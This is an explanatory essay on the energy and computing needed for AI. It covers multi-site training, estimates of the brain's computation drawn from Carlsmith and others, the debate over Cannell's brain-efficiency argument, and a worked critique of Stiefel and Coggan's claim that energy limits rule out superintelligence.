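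Google has since linked four sites on the border of Nebraska and Iowa, all within 100 miles of one another. They will soon have about 1 GW between them for training Gemini, according to neonvagabond.xyz's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. Epoch AI lists Google sites at Omaha, Papillion, Lincoln and Council Bluffs, with a combined capacity of about 510,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2026. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are more than 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI estimates that the pair had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, slightly more than Colossus 2, then the largest single site.

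Training runs over the ordinary internet have been much smaller. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. It used up to 14 servers at a time, with eight GPUs each, on three continents. The servers trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges of data. An exchange took less than 2 minutes when all the servers were in the United States, and the GPUs were working 96 per cent of the time. With servers on three continents, an exchange took nearly 8 minutes, which reduced the GPUs' working time to 83 per cent.

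In 2026 another group trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during the run. The software reduced network traffic by sending only the largest changes to the parameters, in compressed form.

By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 operations and training Covenant-72B about 5 × 10^23. At 40 per cent of its rated speed, a site with 820,000 H100-equivalents, the capacity Epoch AI expected at New Carlisle by June 2026, could do the same arithmetic in about 3 minutes for INTELLECT-1 and 24 minutes for Covenant-72B. These projects show that training over slow links can work, but they are too small to establish how much a model would lose if thousands of sites trained it together. Google's simulations of millions of chips, described earlier,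 do not establish this either, because they dealt with hardware failures.

### Many small devices

Replacing large sites with laptops or phones saves little energy. If a 20-watt device were as efficient as a 1-kilowatt accelerator, it would do a fiftieth of the work, so replacing a million accelerators would take 50 million devices, which would draw the same 1 GW. The devices would need less cooling equipment, but many more power supplies and network connections.

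Memory is a harder obstacle. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model needs 16 terabytes. About 90 accelerators with 180 gigabytes each can hold that, so even a small data centre can store a complete copy. Storing it on laptops with 16 gigabytes each would take 1,000 of them, and they would have to exchange data throughout every training step over home connections thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre.

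A laptop could hold a model of 1 billion parameters. Sending a 16-bit change for every parameter would take 160 seconds at 100 megabits per second. At 1 microjoule per bit, it would use 16 kilojoules, as much as the laptop uses in 13 minutes of computing. If laptops exchanged these changes every hour, communication would add more than a fifth to their energy use. Communication between large sites adds almost nothing to the energy they use.

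Running a finished model is much easier to spread out, because requests from different people are independent. AI agents that collaborate by text also need little bandwidth. A 1,000-word message is about 6,000 bytes, which takes half a millisecond to send over the same home connection. A system of many separate models could therefore cover the whole planet without fast links, as long as each model fits in one place and messages between them don't need replies within a fraction of a second.

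### Where spreading helps

Dividing a system among sites helps most with grid connections. Fourteen 100-megawatt sites can each use spare local capacity and be built at the same time, while a single 1,400-megawatt site may need new transmission lines and its own power station. The benefit is smaller if all the sites depend on the same regional grid.

A system divided among several sites can also reduce its electricity demand more easily. The IEA suggests that data centres could get faster grid connections by agreeing to cut their demand when power is short. A site that switched off for 100 hours a year would lose about 1 per cent of its computing time, and training methods that tolerate missing groups would let the other sites continue.

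Spreading a system across many sites moves work away from crowded grids, which eases local shortages but not global ones. The system needs at least as many accelerators as before, so the shortages of memory and packaging remain. At the 83 per cent compute utilisation that INTELLECT-1 achieved across three continents, it would need about 20 per cent more accelerators to finish in the same time. It would still need electrical transformers at every site, and the same total supply of electricity or slightly more.

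Most of these obstacles come from construction, cost and permission. Manufacturers can build more turbines and memory factories, investors can pay for them, and governments can change the rules for grid connections, although each takes years. Physical limits on energy supply are much further away. A billion accelerators would draw up to 1.5 terawatts, nearly half the world's present average electricity use, but the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which already limits how closely distant processors can work together, but not how many there can be.

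## Estimates of required computation drawn from the brain

The number of accelerators a machine intelligence would need depends on how much computing its work takes. The human brain does that work on about 20 watts, so researchers have long used it as a yardstick. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil based forecasts of machine intelligence on when computers would match the brain's processing power.

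Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to estimate this. He sought an amount of computing that would be enough, which may be far more than the minimum. He likens the problem to building a bridge out of bricks after seeing only one bridge, made of steel. The builder can work out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel, but a better design might need fewer.

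### Modelling the brain's mechanisms

Carlsmith puts most weight on an estimate based on the brain's cells. Neurons, the main signalling cells, send electrical pulses called spikes along branching fibres that meet other neurons at junctions called synapses. A spike arriving at a synapse makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second.

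In a simple model, each time a spike arrives at a synapse, it takes about one FLOP to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's total. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs in case synapses are more complicated, so the whole brain needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Computing when each neuron fires fits within the same range if it takes between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron. A million FLOP/s per neuron would cover a version of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the currents through a neuron's membrane. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think these equations are more detailed than necessary.

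The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate, because nobody knows exactly how the brain learns. Several experts were comfortable with 1 to 100 FLOP per arriving spike, which would leave the range unchanged. Energy use provides a rough check. By one estimate, ordinary signalling takes more than half of the energy used by the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. If computation is roughly proportional to energy use, adding learning would less than double the total.

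The brain also uses slower chemical signals, and cells other than neurons take part in signalling. Carlsmith expects these to add little computation, even where they matter to behaviour. For example, a neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of neuropeptides, which are larger signalling molecules, and these then spread to whole groups of cells.

The range could still be badly wrong. It assumes that a model needs to compute at a synapse only when a spike arrives. If the model had to update every synapse each millisecond, even one FLOP per update would bring the total to 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP/s. One research group trained a deep neural network to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron, and simulating the whole brain with such networks could take about 10^21 FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so a model that left out individual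 neurons might need less than 10^13 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing, while noting that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary.

### Scaling up from vision

Another approach is to find a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, then scale up. Moravec used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which sends its output to the brain along about a million fibres. He assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, that each detection takes 100 calculations, and that each fibre needs ten detections a second. This gives 10^9 calculations a second for the retina. The brain is 1,000 to a million times larger, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy use or synapses, so the whole brain would need 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second.

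The retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as adapting to changes in light and anticipating the path of moving objects. Neural networks that predict the retina's actual output need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. But nobody has shown that the task requires networks that large, and Carlsmith treats the result as weak evidence for a higher figure.

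For the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, Carlsmith started from an image classifier that uses 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the classifier would need 10^10 FLOP/s to match their speed. To scale this up, he had to guess how much of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much more computing the classifier would need to be as good as a person. The high case uses only the primary visual cortex (V1).

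| Case | Part of the brain doing comparable work | Share of the whole brain | Extra computing to match people | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of visual cortex | 0.1–1% | 10 times | 10^13–10^14 |
| Middle | 1% of visual cortex | 0.01–0.1% | 100 times | 10^15–10^16 |
| High | 1% of V1 | 0.003–0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16–3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up". The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of task. A program that locates several objects in a picture used 300 times as many operations as the classifier, so starting from it could raise the estimates by a few orders of magnitude.

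The fraction of the visual cortex that classifies images may not be well defined, since activity in a mouse's V1 also reflects how the mouse is moving and where it thinks it is in a maze. Carlsmith compares the question to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The overlap between this range and the one from neurons and synapses therefore only mildly supports either.

### The energy bound

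The brain's power supply offers a check that needs almost no neuroscience. The Landauer limit, the least heat released by erasing one bit, rises with temperature. The relevant temperature is that of the blood and skull, which carry the brain's heat away. At about 310 kelvin the limit is 2.97 × 10^-21 joules, so the most bits that the brain could erase is

20 W / (2.97 × 10^-21 J) ≈ 7 × 10^21 per second

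An ideal computer that erased one bit per FLOP could therefore do 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s on the same power. Carlsmith lowers this estimate to about 10^21 for 8-bit arithmetic, and to about 10^19 for current multiplier designs, which implies about 700 bit erasures per FLOP.

So far this limits only what a computer could do on 20 watts. To put an upper bound on the computation needed to match the brain, one must also assume that a computer can reproduce the effect of each bit the brain erases with at most one FLOP. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020*, Riedel, a physicist, thought it very unlikely that more than one FLOP per bit would be necessary, provided that a digital computer can simulate what the brain does with modest overhead. He thought there was a small chance that it can't.

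His main reason was that thinking discards a great deal of information. Trillions of photons bounce off a rock flying towards someone's head, and the brain has to reduce them to a decision to dodge left or right. Allowing one FLOP for each bit the brain erases also looks generous if an ordinary multiplier erases hundreds of bits per FLOP.

In principle, some computations can take an enormous number of steps without losing any information. Splitting a number into its two prime factors is an example, because the number and its factors determine each other. If the brain did much of its work while erasing almost nothing, the energy bound would not apply. Michael Frank, a reversible-computing researcher, told Carlsmith that some brain processes might come close to this. Most of the experts, however, thought the computing required was far below the bound.

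Riedel also expected the brain to be far from the Landauer limit. Most of the brain's heat comes from keeping cells alive and from other processes that do no computation, and biological systems sometimes use billions of molecules to convey about 5 bits. The bound is therefore useful mainly for ruling out extremely high estimates.

A conventional chip would be far from the limit too, since a reliable switch that discards its signal needs around 100 kT each time it changes. On 20 watts, a chip made of such switches could make about 5 × 10^19 changes a second. At 700 changes per FLOP, that is about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, even if its wires used no energy. This is within the range estimated from neurons and synapses, so whether such a chip could match the brain on 20 watts depends on where in that range the brain falls.

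### Communication capacity

The last approach estimates computation from how much information the brain moves around. Extra processors are of little use if data can't reach them quickly enough, so a system's communication capacity gives some idea of how much computing it can use. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith describes two such estimates, neither of which he checked.

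Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, judged that the brain's communication capacity was similar to or lower than that of an Nvidia V100, a GPU that performs up to about 10^14 FLOP/s. That would put the brain at 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The research group AI Impacts counted spikes crossing synapses as steps in a standard test of how fast supercomputers search a network, and estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 steps a second. Eight leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP for each step. Applying that ratio to the brain gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

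The two results differ by a factor of at least 100, largely because they come from comparing the brain with different machines. A supercomputer's ratio of computing to communication depends on what its designers could build and what its customers wanted to run, and there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio in the brain.

### What the estimates mean in watts

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per cent. These are the personal judgements of a philosopher, who stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. He also warned that the people he interviewed may have leaned towards lower figures.

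At the rated 16-bit efficiency of Nvidia's B300, 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 490 watts.

| FLOP/s | Where the figure comes from | B300s at rated speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | low end from neurons and synapses | less than 1% of one | 5 W |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's central judgement | just under half of one | 490 W |
| 10^17 | high end from neurons and synapses | 44 | 49 kW |
| 10^21 | Carlsmith gives less than 10% to needing more | 440,000 | 490 MW |
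| 7 × 10^21 | energy bound | 3.1 million | 3.4 GW |

The power figures leave out cooling and assume the chips run at their rated speed. At the efficiency researchers measured for the B300 on a large image-recognition model, 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 1.4 kilowatts. At rated efficiency, 10^21 FLOP/s would need about half the power available for computing at the largest existing AI site. Only estimates near the energy bound would require more power than any single site now has.

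Memory could be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Storing one byte for each synapse would take 100 to 1,000 terabytes, which would fill 560 to 5,600 accelerators with 180 gigabytes each. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store every synapse in his brain simulation, so the program had to regenerate its wiring at each time step. Chips that hold one very large model can divide their computing power among many copies of it running at once, but somebody who wanted only one mind would still have to buy enough memory to hold the whole model.

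### Cannell's argument that the brain is near the limit

If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, about 24 times as many as a B300. In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, argued that engineers will not be able to build hardware much more efficient than the brain. If he is right, chips will have nearly stopped improving in efficiency by the time they match the brain.

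Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, invited people to test Cannell's argument and included his summary of it. Computers consist of parts that can't shrink below a few nanometres. At that size, each part needs many times the Landauer energy to work reliably at speed. Cannell treats a wire as a chain of such parts, each of which uses energy to pass on a bit. Reversible logic could avoid some of the losses, but in his view the penalties in size and speed are enormous. He concludes that the brain makes nearly the best possible trade-offs for a 10-watt computer, and that chips are approaching the same limits from a different direction.

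Cannell supported this with a calculation of the brain's minimum power. He assumed about 10^18 nanometres of nerve fibre (a million kilometres), carrying an average of 10 bits a second. If carrying a bit takes 10^-19 joules per nanometre, the fibres need about 1 watt. He also estimated that the brain performs 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic calculations a second at a minimum of about 10^-15 joules each, which adds 0.1 to 1 watt. The total is within about a factor of ten of the power the brain actually uses.

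One commenter asked how a synapse could be near the limit when passing on a single spike takes about 10,000 signalling molecules and thousands of ions, which the cell must then pump back. Cannell replied that a synapse needs about 8 bits of precision to store a connection strength, multiply the incoming signal by it and adjust it during learning. In a device that represents numbers by amounts of charge, each extra bit requires four times as many charges, so 8 bits requires roughly 65,000.

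That helps explain the large number of ions, but the answer depends heavily on the 8-bit figure. Cannell also cites measurements of about 5 bits in real synapses, which would take only about 1,000 charges and lower his minimum energy for a synapse by a factor of 64.

In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), the physicist Steven Byrnes disputes the figure for wires. He points out that physics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit a given distance. When a transistor raises the voltage at one end of a short wire on a chip, the voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire, so the wire is not a chain of separate bits that must be erased at each nanometre.

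Byrnes attributes the energy losses in present chips to a voltage mismatch. Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to send a clear signal down a wire. Designers use the higher voltage for both. Because energy rises with the square of the voltage, the wires use roughly 500,000 times more energy than necessary.

Possible remedies include tiny voltage converters beside each transistor and mechanical switches that carry hundreds of electron charges and so respond to a much lower voltage. Byrnes thinks several of these are sound in principle but doesn't expect chipmakers to adopt them soon.

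*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) reprints another contestant's calculation, which tests Cannell's figure on a real cable. A 1-watt signal sent down 100 metres of thick coaxial cable loses 0.906 watts as heat. In theory the cable can carry about 160 billion bits a second, so it loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, compared with Cannell's proposed minimum of about 10. This disproves Cannell's figure as a general law, but the figure could still be a practical limit for chips, because the cable is far thicker than any wire that fits on one.

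Cannell later said he regretted calling the limit "fundamental" and had meant it for tightly packed wires that lose their signal energy. He still thought it significant that nerve fibres and chip wires use similar amounts of energy despite being made so differently. His figure is also close to the actual losses in present chips, which Byrnes considers a coincidence because ordinary formulas for wires at transistor voltages give a similar number. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it. He described himself as a layman, but the cable calculation and standard circuit theory both support his change of mind.

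**Reversible logic.** Cannell holds that any reliable erasure must release about 40 kT, and he quoted Frank in support. DaemonicSigil disagreed in *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, calculating that a slow enough sequence of steps can erase a bit reliably for much less. Frank then joined the discussion and explained that the quoted remark concerned conventional circuits, which throw their signal energy away. Gentler methods can do better in theory, but they take longer, and most analyses ignore the energy that their control mechanisms would use.

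Cannell also objects that reversible computers have to store intermediate results and let errors build up. The storage may be manageable. Riedel cites a method by Charles Bennett that makes a large computation at worst two or three times slower, with a modest increase in memory. Riedel adds that using it is pointless while chips still lose thousands of kT per operation for other reasons.

*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) confirms that correcting errors always releases some heat, which grows with the length of the computation. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, the correction has to remove about ε log₂(1/ε) bits per step. With one error in a million steps, that is 0.00002 bits, so the minimum heat is about 1/50,000 of the minimum for erasing one bit at every step. Errors alone therefore don't cancel the advantage of reversible logic.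 The practical difficulties Frank described are a stronger reason for doubt, especially since the best reversible chip so far has saved only about 30 per cent.

Several readers accepted much of the physics but not the conclusion. One questioned whether energy use mattered, since a machine using 1,000 times as much power as a brain would still cost less to run than a worker on the minimum wage. At $60 per megawatt-hour, 20 kilowatts costs $1.20 an hour. Cannell answered that all the world's energy would support only about 250 million such machines. The world's present electricity supply would support about 160 million. Both agreed that GPU production was a much tighter limit at the time.

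Even if Cannell were right about the efficiency limit on 10-watt computers, engineers could build a more capable system by making it larger. The brain had to fit inside a skull and run on the energy a body could supply, while a data centre can use a million times as much power.

Cannell's claim that hardware has little room beyond the brain depends on how much computing the brain does. If the brain does 10^13 FLOP/s, a B300 is already about four times as efficient. If it does 10^15, the estimated ceiling for conventional 16-bit arithmetic, 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J, is about six times the brain's efficiency. If it does 10^17, the brain is slightly more efficient than even the generous ceiling for 4-bit arithmetic. Cannell's own estimate of 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic calculations a second does not put the brain that close to the ceiling, even if each calculation takes a few FLOP.

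The two kinds of operation also may not be comparable. A commenter on the prize results noted that a person asked to multiply two long decimals might take several minutes, a rate of less than 0.01 FLOP/s. Chips do arithmetic directly, but nobody can yet translate what synapses contribute to thought into a definite number of multiplications. Carlsmith partly avoids this problem by asking only how much computing would be enough to do the same tasks as the brain.

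### Comparing learning with thinking

Reilly and Lloyd conclude nearly the opposite of Cannell. They think digital machines are far less efficient than the brain because of their design, and that physics would allow much more efficient designs. Training a large language model takes megawatts, they write, while a brain that performs comparably runs on about 20 watts. They put the gap at a factor of 10^5 and suggest that advanced AI may come to resemble biochemistry more than digital logic.

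Chips are far from the physical limits, as the paper claims. By its figures, one operation of a "5 nm" transistor releases about 10^-16 joules, roughly 35,000 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. But the factor of 10^5 comes from comparing the power of a machine that is learning with that of a brain that has already learned, without accounting for how long each process lasts.

At 20 watts, the brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in 20 years. A 30-day training run at two megawatts, 10^5 times the brain's power, uses about 1.4 million kilowatt-hours, or about 400 times as much, and the trained model can then serve millions of people. For running a trained model, the ratio is about 24 if the brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s and the B300 reaches its rated speed. Neither ratio measures efficiency precisely, but both are far below 10^5.

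Reilly and Lloyd also calculate that the chemistry of one human body performs 10^20 to 10^22 operations a second, about as many as all the world's electronic computers perform. They count every chemical bond that forms or breaks. Most of those reactions keep cells alive, so the total is little help in estimating how much computing a mind needs.

All of Carlsmith's estimates are for the computation needed to run a finished system. Training one can take far more. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, played about 5 million games against itself in training.

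The computation needed to train a system depends on how much it learns from each example, which can't be determined by measuring the brain's power or counting its synapses. Multiplying the brain's FLOP/s by the length of a childhood doesn't settle the question either. At 10^15 FLOP/s, 20 years comes to about 6 × 10^23 operations, close to the 5 × 10^23 used to train Covenant-72B, a language model that volunteers trained over the internet. But a child begins with a brain shaped by evolution and learns from seeing, touching and moving, while the model began with random parameters and learned from text. Carlsmith therefore warns that a computer able to run a mind could exist long before anyone has the computing power and data to train one.

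## The argument that energy rules out superintelligence, tested against existing AI systems

The brain's low power consumption has also led some researchers to argue that machines built from today's kind of chips will never surpass it. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, calculate that a superintelligence, a machine significantly more intelligent than people, would need far more electricity than any country can generate. They don't rule out such a machine in principle, but expect it would have to work more like living tissue, perhaps with large organic molecules in place of transistors.

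### The equation

Stiefel and Coggan multiply four numbers:

P = P_brain × f × G × s

P_brain is the power of one brain, taken here as 12 watts rather than the usual 20. The factor f is how many times as much energy a computer needs as a brain does for the same work. G is the number of brains the machine has to match, and s is the margin by which it has to beat them.

They set G at 8 billion, the world's population in 2022, because people achieve far more in groups than alone. For s they chose 3. Writers often suggest that a superintelligence would stand to people as people stand to great apes, and a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human one. With f at 2.7 × 10^13, the result is

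12 W × (2.7 × 10^13) × (8 × 10^9) × 3 ≈ 7.8 × 10^24 W

This is about 65 million times the power of all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If the machine only has to beat one brain, G is 1 and the power falls to 9.7 × 10^14 watts. That is still about 800 times the 1.2 × 10^12 watts that American power stations could generate in 2022.

Stiefel and Coggan compare their formula to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy from several uncertain quantities, and invite readers to substitute other values. But they maintain that any reasonable values would put the power requirement orders of magnitude above a large industrial nation's supply.

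G is the easiest value to challenge. By their own definition, a single machine significantly more intelligent than any individual would already be a superintelligence. They also acknowledge that ten people working together don't produce ten times the output of one. Much of what 8 billion brains do is duplication, since each has to run its own body and make sense of its own surroundings. The one-brain case is therefore the better test of whether a superintelligence could exist, and its result depends almost entirely on f.

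### Where the inefficiency factor comes from

Stiefel and Coggan took f from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss programme that simulated parts of the mouse brain in great biological detail. One simulation of 10 million neurons in the cortex drew about 270 kilowatts. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so they scaled the figure up to 2.7 gigawatts (GW).

They then give the brain's advantage as a factor of 9 × 10^8, but 2.7 GW divided by 12 watts is 2.25 × 10^8. Finally, they multiply their factor by 30,000 to get f, because the supercomputer needed more than eight hours to simulate one second of brain activity, which is about 30,000 times slower than real time. This adjustment is sound, since the machine draws power throughout the simulation. With the division corrected, f is about 6.8 × 10^12.

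Correcting the error reduces the estimate only by a factor of four. A machine three times as capable as one brain would still need 2.4 × 10^14 watts, 200 times American generating capacity.

More importantly, Stiefel and Coggan concede elsewhere in the paper that a machine might reproduce what a brain does without copying its biology, and that this could reduce the requirement by a factor of 1,000. They write that such a saving would reduce the problem without solving it. In the one-brain case, however, it brings even their uncorrected figure down to 9.7 × 10^11 watts, just below American capacity. With the correction, the machine would need a fifth of that capacity. Nobody would build such a machine, but this result contradicts their claim that every reasonable set of values requires far more power than a large nation can supply.

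The inefficiency also varies from one simulation to another. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) describes a model of the mouse cortex, also with nearly 10 million neurons, that ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It took 32 seconds to simulate one second, about 900 times faster than the Blue Brain example. Fugaku is a much bigger machine, so the higher speed doesn't by itself show that the simulation used less energy. But Fugaku draws roughly 30 megawatts at full load, so even if the simulation used the whole machine, each simulated second took about 1 gigajoule, compared with 7.8 for Blue Brain. The two models differ in what they include, so the eightfold saving is only a rough indication of the difference in efficiency.

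Counting operations shows more clearly how much of the simulation's work goes into biological detail. The Blue Brain figures imply about 4 × 10^23 operations for each second of human thought. That is roughly 400 million times the 10^15 that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match the brain, and about 60 times the number of bits that a brain running on 20 watts could erase in a second. If one operation can replace one erased bit, as Riedel thought very likely, nearly all of the simulation's work isn't needed to match what the brain computes.

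### Does equal intelligence need equal computation?

Stiefel and Coggan would reject that conclusion, because they assume that a machine can equal human intelligence only by performing equally complex computation at the same rate. They doubt that clever programming can avoid this requirement, because they consider clever algorithms neither robust nor adaptable. They compare the machine and the brain to a car and an ox, which are different but must do the same work to pull a cart a given distance.

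The comparison counts against the argument. The car does the same work on the cart without reproducing the chemistry of the ox's muscles. Engineers who tried to pull the cart by simulating every molecule in an ox would use vastly more energy than the ox, and the amount they used would not show how much fuel a car needs. The value of f likewise reflects the energy needed to imitate neurons. Physicists can calculate how much work it takes to move a cart, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much computation it takes to have a particular idea.

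Sandberg (2016) had made much the same objection seven years earlier in *Energetics of the brain and AI*. An AI designed from scratch might work directly with high-level concepts. Its energy use would then depend on the energy needed to process those concepts and have little to do with the energy billions of neurons use to fire. Sandberg expected such shortcuts unless the human way of thinking turned out to be the best or the easiest to build.

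Even some forecasters who were very sceptical about AI did not assume that matching human intelligence would take as much computation as the brain uses. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) concludes that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning human-level machine intelligence, is as cheap as human labour by 2043, it will almost certainly be because it needs far less computation than the brain. If it needed a thousandth as much, chipmakers would have to improve cost and energy efficiency only a hundredfold. The paper says that computers already have efficient methods for vision and mathematics, which take up a lot of the human brain, but that the first AGI systems may be extremely wasteful.

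The equation remains useful with other values of f. The last two rows of this table use the rated efficiency of Nvidia's B300 chip and leave out cooling.

| Basis for f | f | Power to beat one brain threefold | Power to beat 8 billion brains threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiefel and Coggan, as printed | 2.7 × 10^13 | 9.7 × 10^14 W | 7.8 × 10^24 W |
| Division corrected | 6.8 × 10^12 | 2.4 × 10^14 W | 1.9 × 10^24 W |
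| Corrected, with their 1,000-fold saving | 6.8 × 10^9 | 2.4 × 10^11 W | 1.9 × 10^21 W |
| Brain needs 10^21 FLOP/s | 4.1 × 10^7 | 1.5 × 10^9 W | 1.2 × 10^19 W |
| Brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s | 41 | 1,500 W | 1.2 × 10^13 W |

Even if matching the brain took 10^21 FLOP/s, far more than Carlsmith thought likely, a machine with three times that computing power would need 1.5 GW, which the largest sites that companies are now building could supply.

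### The energy used to train current models

Existing AI systems allow a more direct test, because their developers have begun to disclose how much computation these systems take. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the company's internal records of how its models have improved. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new records for capability.

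At the 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J of Nvidia's H100, and with the chips doing useful work at 40 per cent of their rated speed, the energy is

10^26 / (1.4 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 1.8 × 10^14 J ≈ 50 GWh

That is about 0.01 per cent of the electricity that the world's data centres used in 2025. The largest existing site could supply it in about two days. Cooling and other equipment would raise the total to between 65 and 76 GWh.

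On the corrected figures, a machine three times as capable as one brain, run with Blue Brain's methods, would use the same 50 GWh in three-quarters of a second. And 10^26 operations would simulate only four minutes of one person's thought.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic later confirmed that the figure of 10^26 covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. But Vladimir Nesov commented on that post that the word "most" means Anthropic's largest models could have used more.

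Other companies' models probably have. The highest public estimate, from Our World in Data using Epoch AI's database, is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By the same method, that is about 470 GWh, or 0.1 per cent of data centres' annual use. About half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, and many of those are among the newest, so a model without an estimate may have used more. Outside estimates can also be too high, as Anthropic says they usually have been for Claude.

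Developing a new model takes more computing power than a single training run. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need so much of it to run experiments and generate training data. At full power, the New Carlisle site that Anthropic uses could supply about 180 runs of 50 GWh each in a year. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power, which would make it easier to estimate the total needed to develop a model.

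### What these systems can and can't do

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The day after its release, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

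The model behind the proof may be one of the exceptions that took more than 10^26 operations to train. If it took ten times that many, training would have used about 500 GWh, still only 0.1 per cent of the electricity data centres use in a year.

Stiefel and Coggan anticipated successes of this kind. They described chess programs as superhuman, but argued that chess is a formal game of logic, very different from acting in the real world. They said that building a footpath, which involves planning and handling a variety of tools and materials, demanded more computation than any AI system of 2023 could perform. Mathematics is formal too, so the proof alone does not show that a machine has matched human intelligence in general.

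Physical tasks are still difficult for general-purpose models. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had such models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. AI systems also have weaker judgement than people about research. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better proposal from pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts' judgements 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people.

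Models also learn from far more text than a person does. Someone who heard 20,000 words a day for 20 years would hear roughly 146 million words. The volunteer-trained Covenant-72B learned from more than 5,000 times as many, and it is small by current standards.

Lists of such weaknesses go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities AI systems need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

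A model that writes 100 tokens a second draws something like 640 watts, by an estimate explained below. A human brain simulated at the corrected Blue Brain rate would draw 8 × 10^13 watts, more than 100 billion times as much. The energy argument therefore holds only if a skill at which models are still weak, such as handling tools or judging research proposals, needs billions of times as much power as mathematics and programming do. No known result suggests that, although physical skills may well take more computation than language does.

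### The energy of use

A trained model uses energy for every token it writes. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, meaning a parameter used for that token. Companies rarely publish the number of active parameters, but Nesov guesses that recent versions of Claude Opus have about 450 billion, which implies 9 × 10^11 operations per token. Writing text uses less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than training does. At a tenth of the H100's rated efficiency, each token would take about 6.4 joules.

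Speech at 150 words a minute is about 3.3 tokens a second. A model writing at that speed would use about 21 watts, almost the same as a brain. The match is partly a coincidence, because the parameter count and the efficiency are both guesses. The 21-watt figure also depends on the chip serving many users at once.

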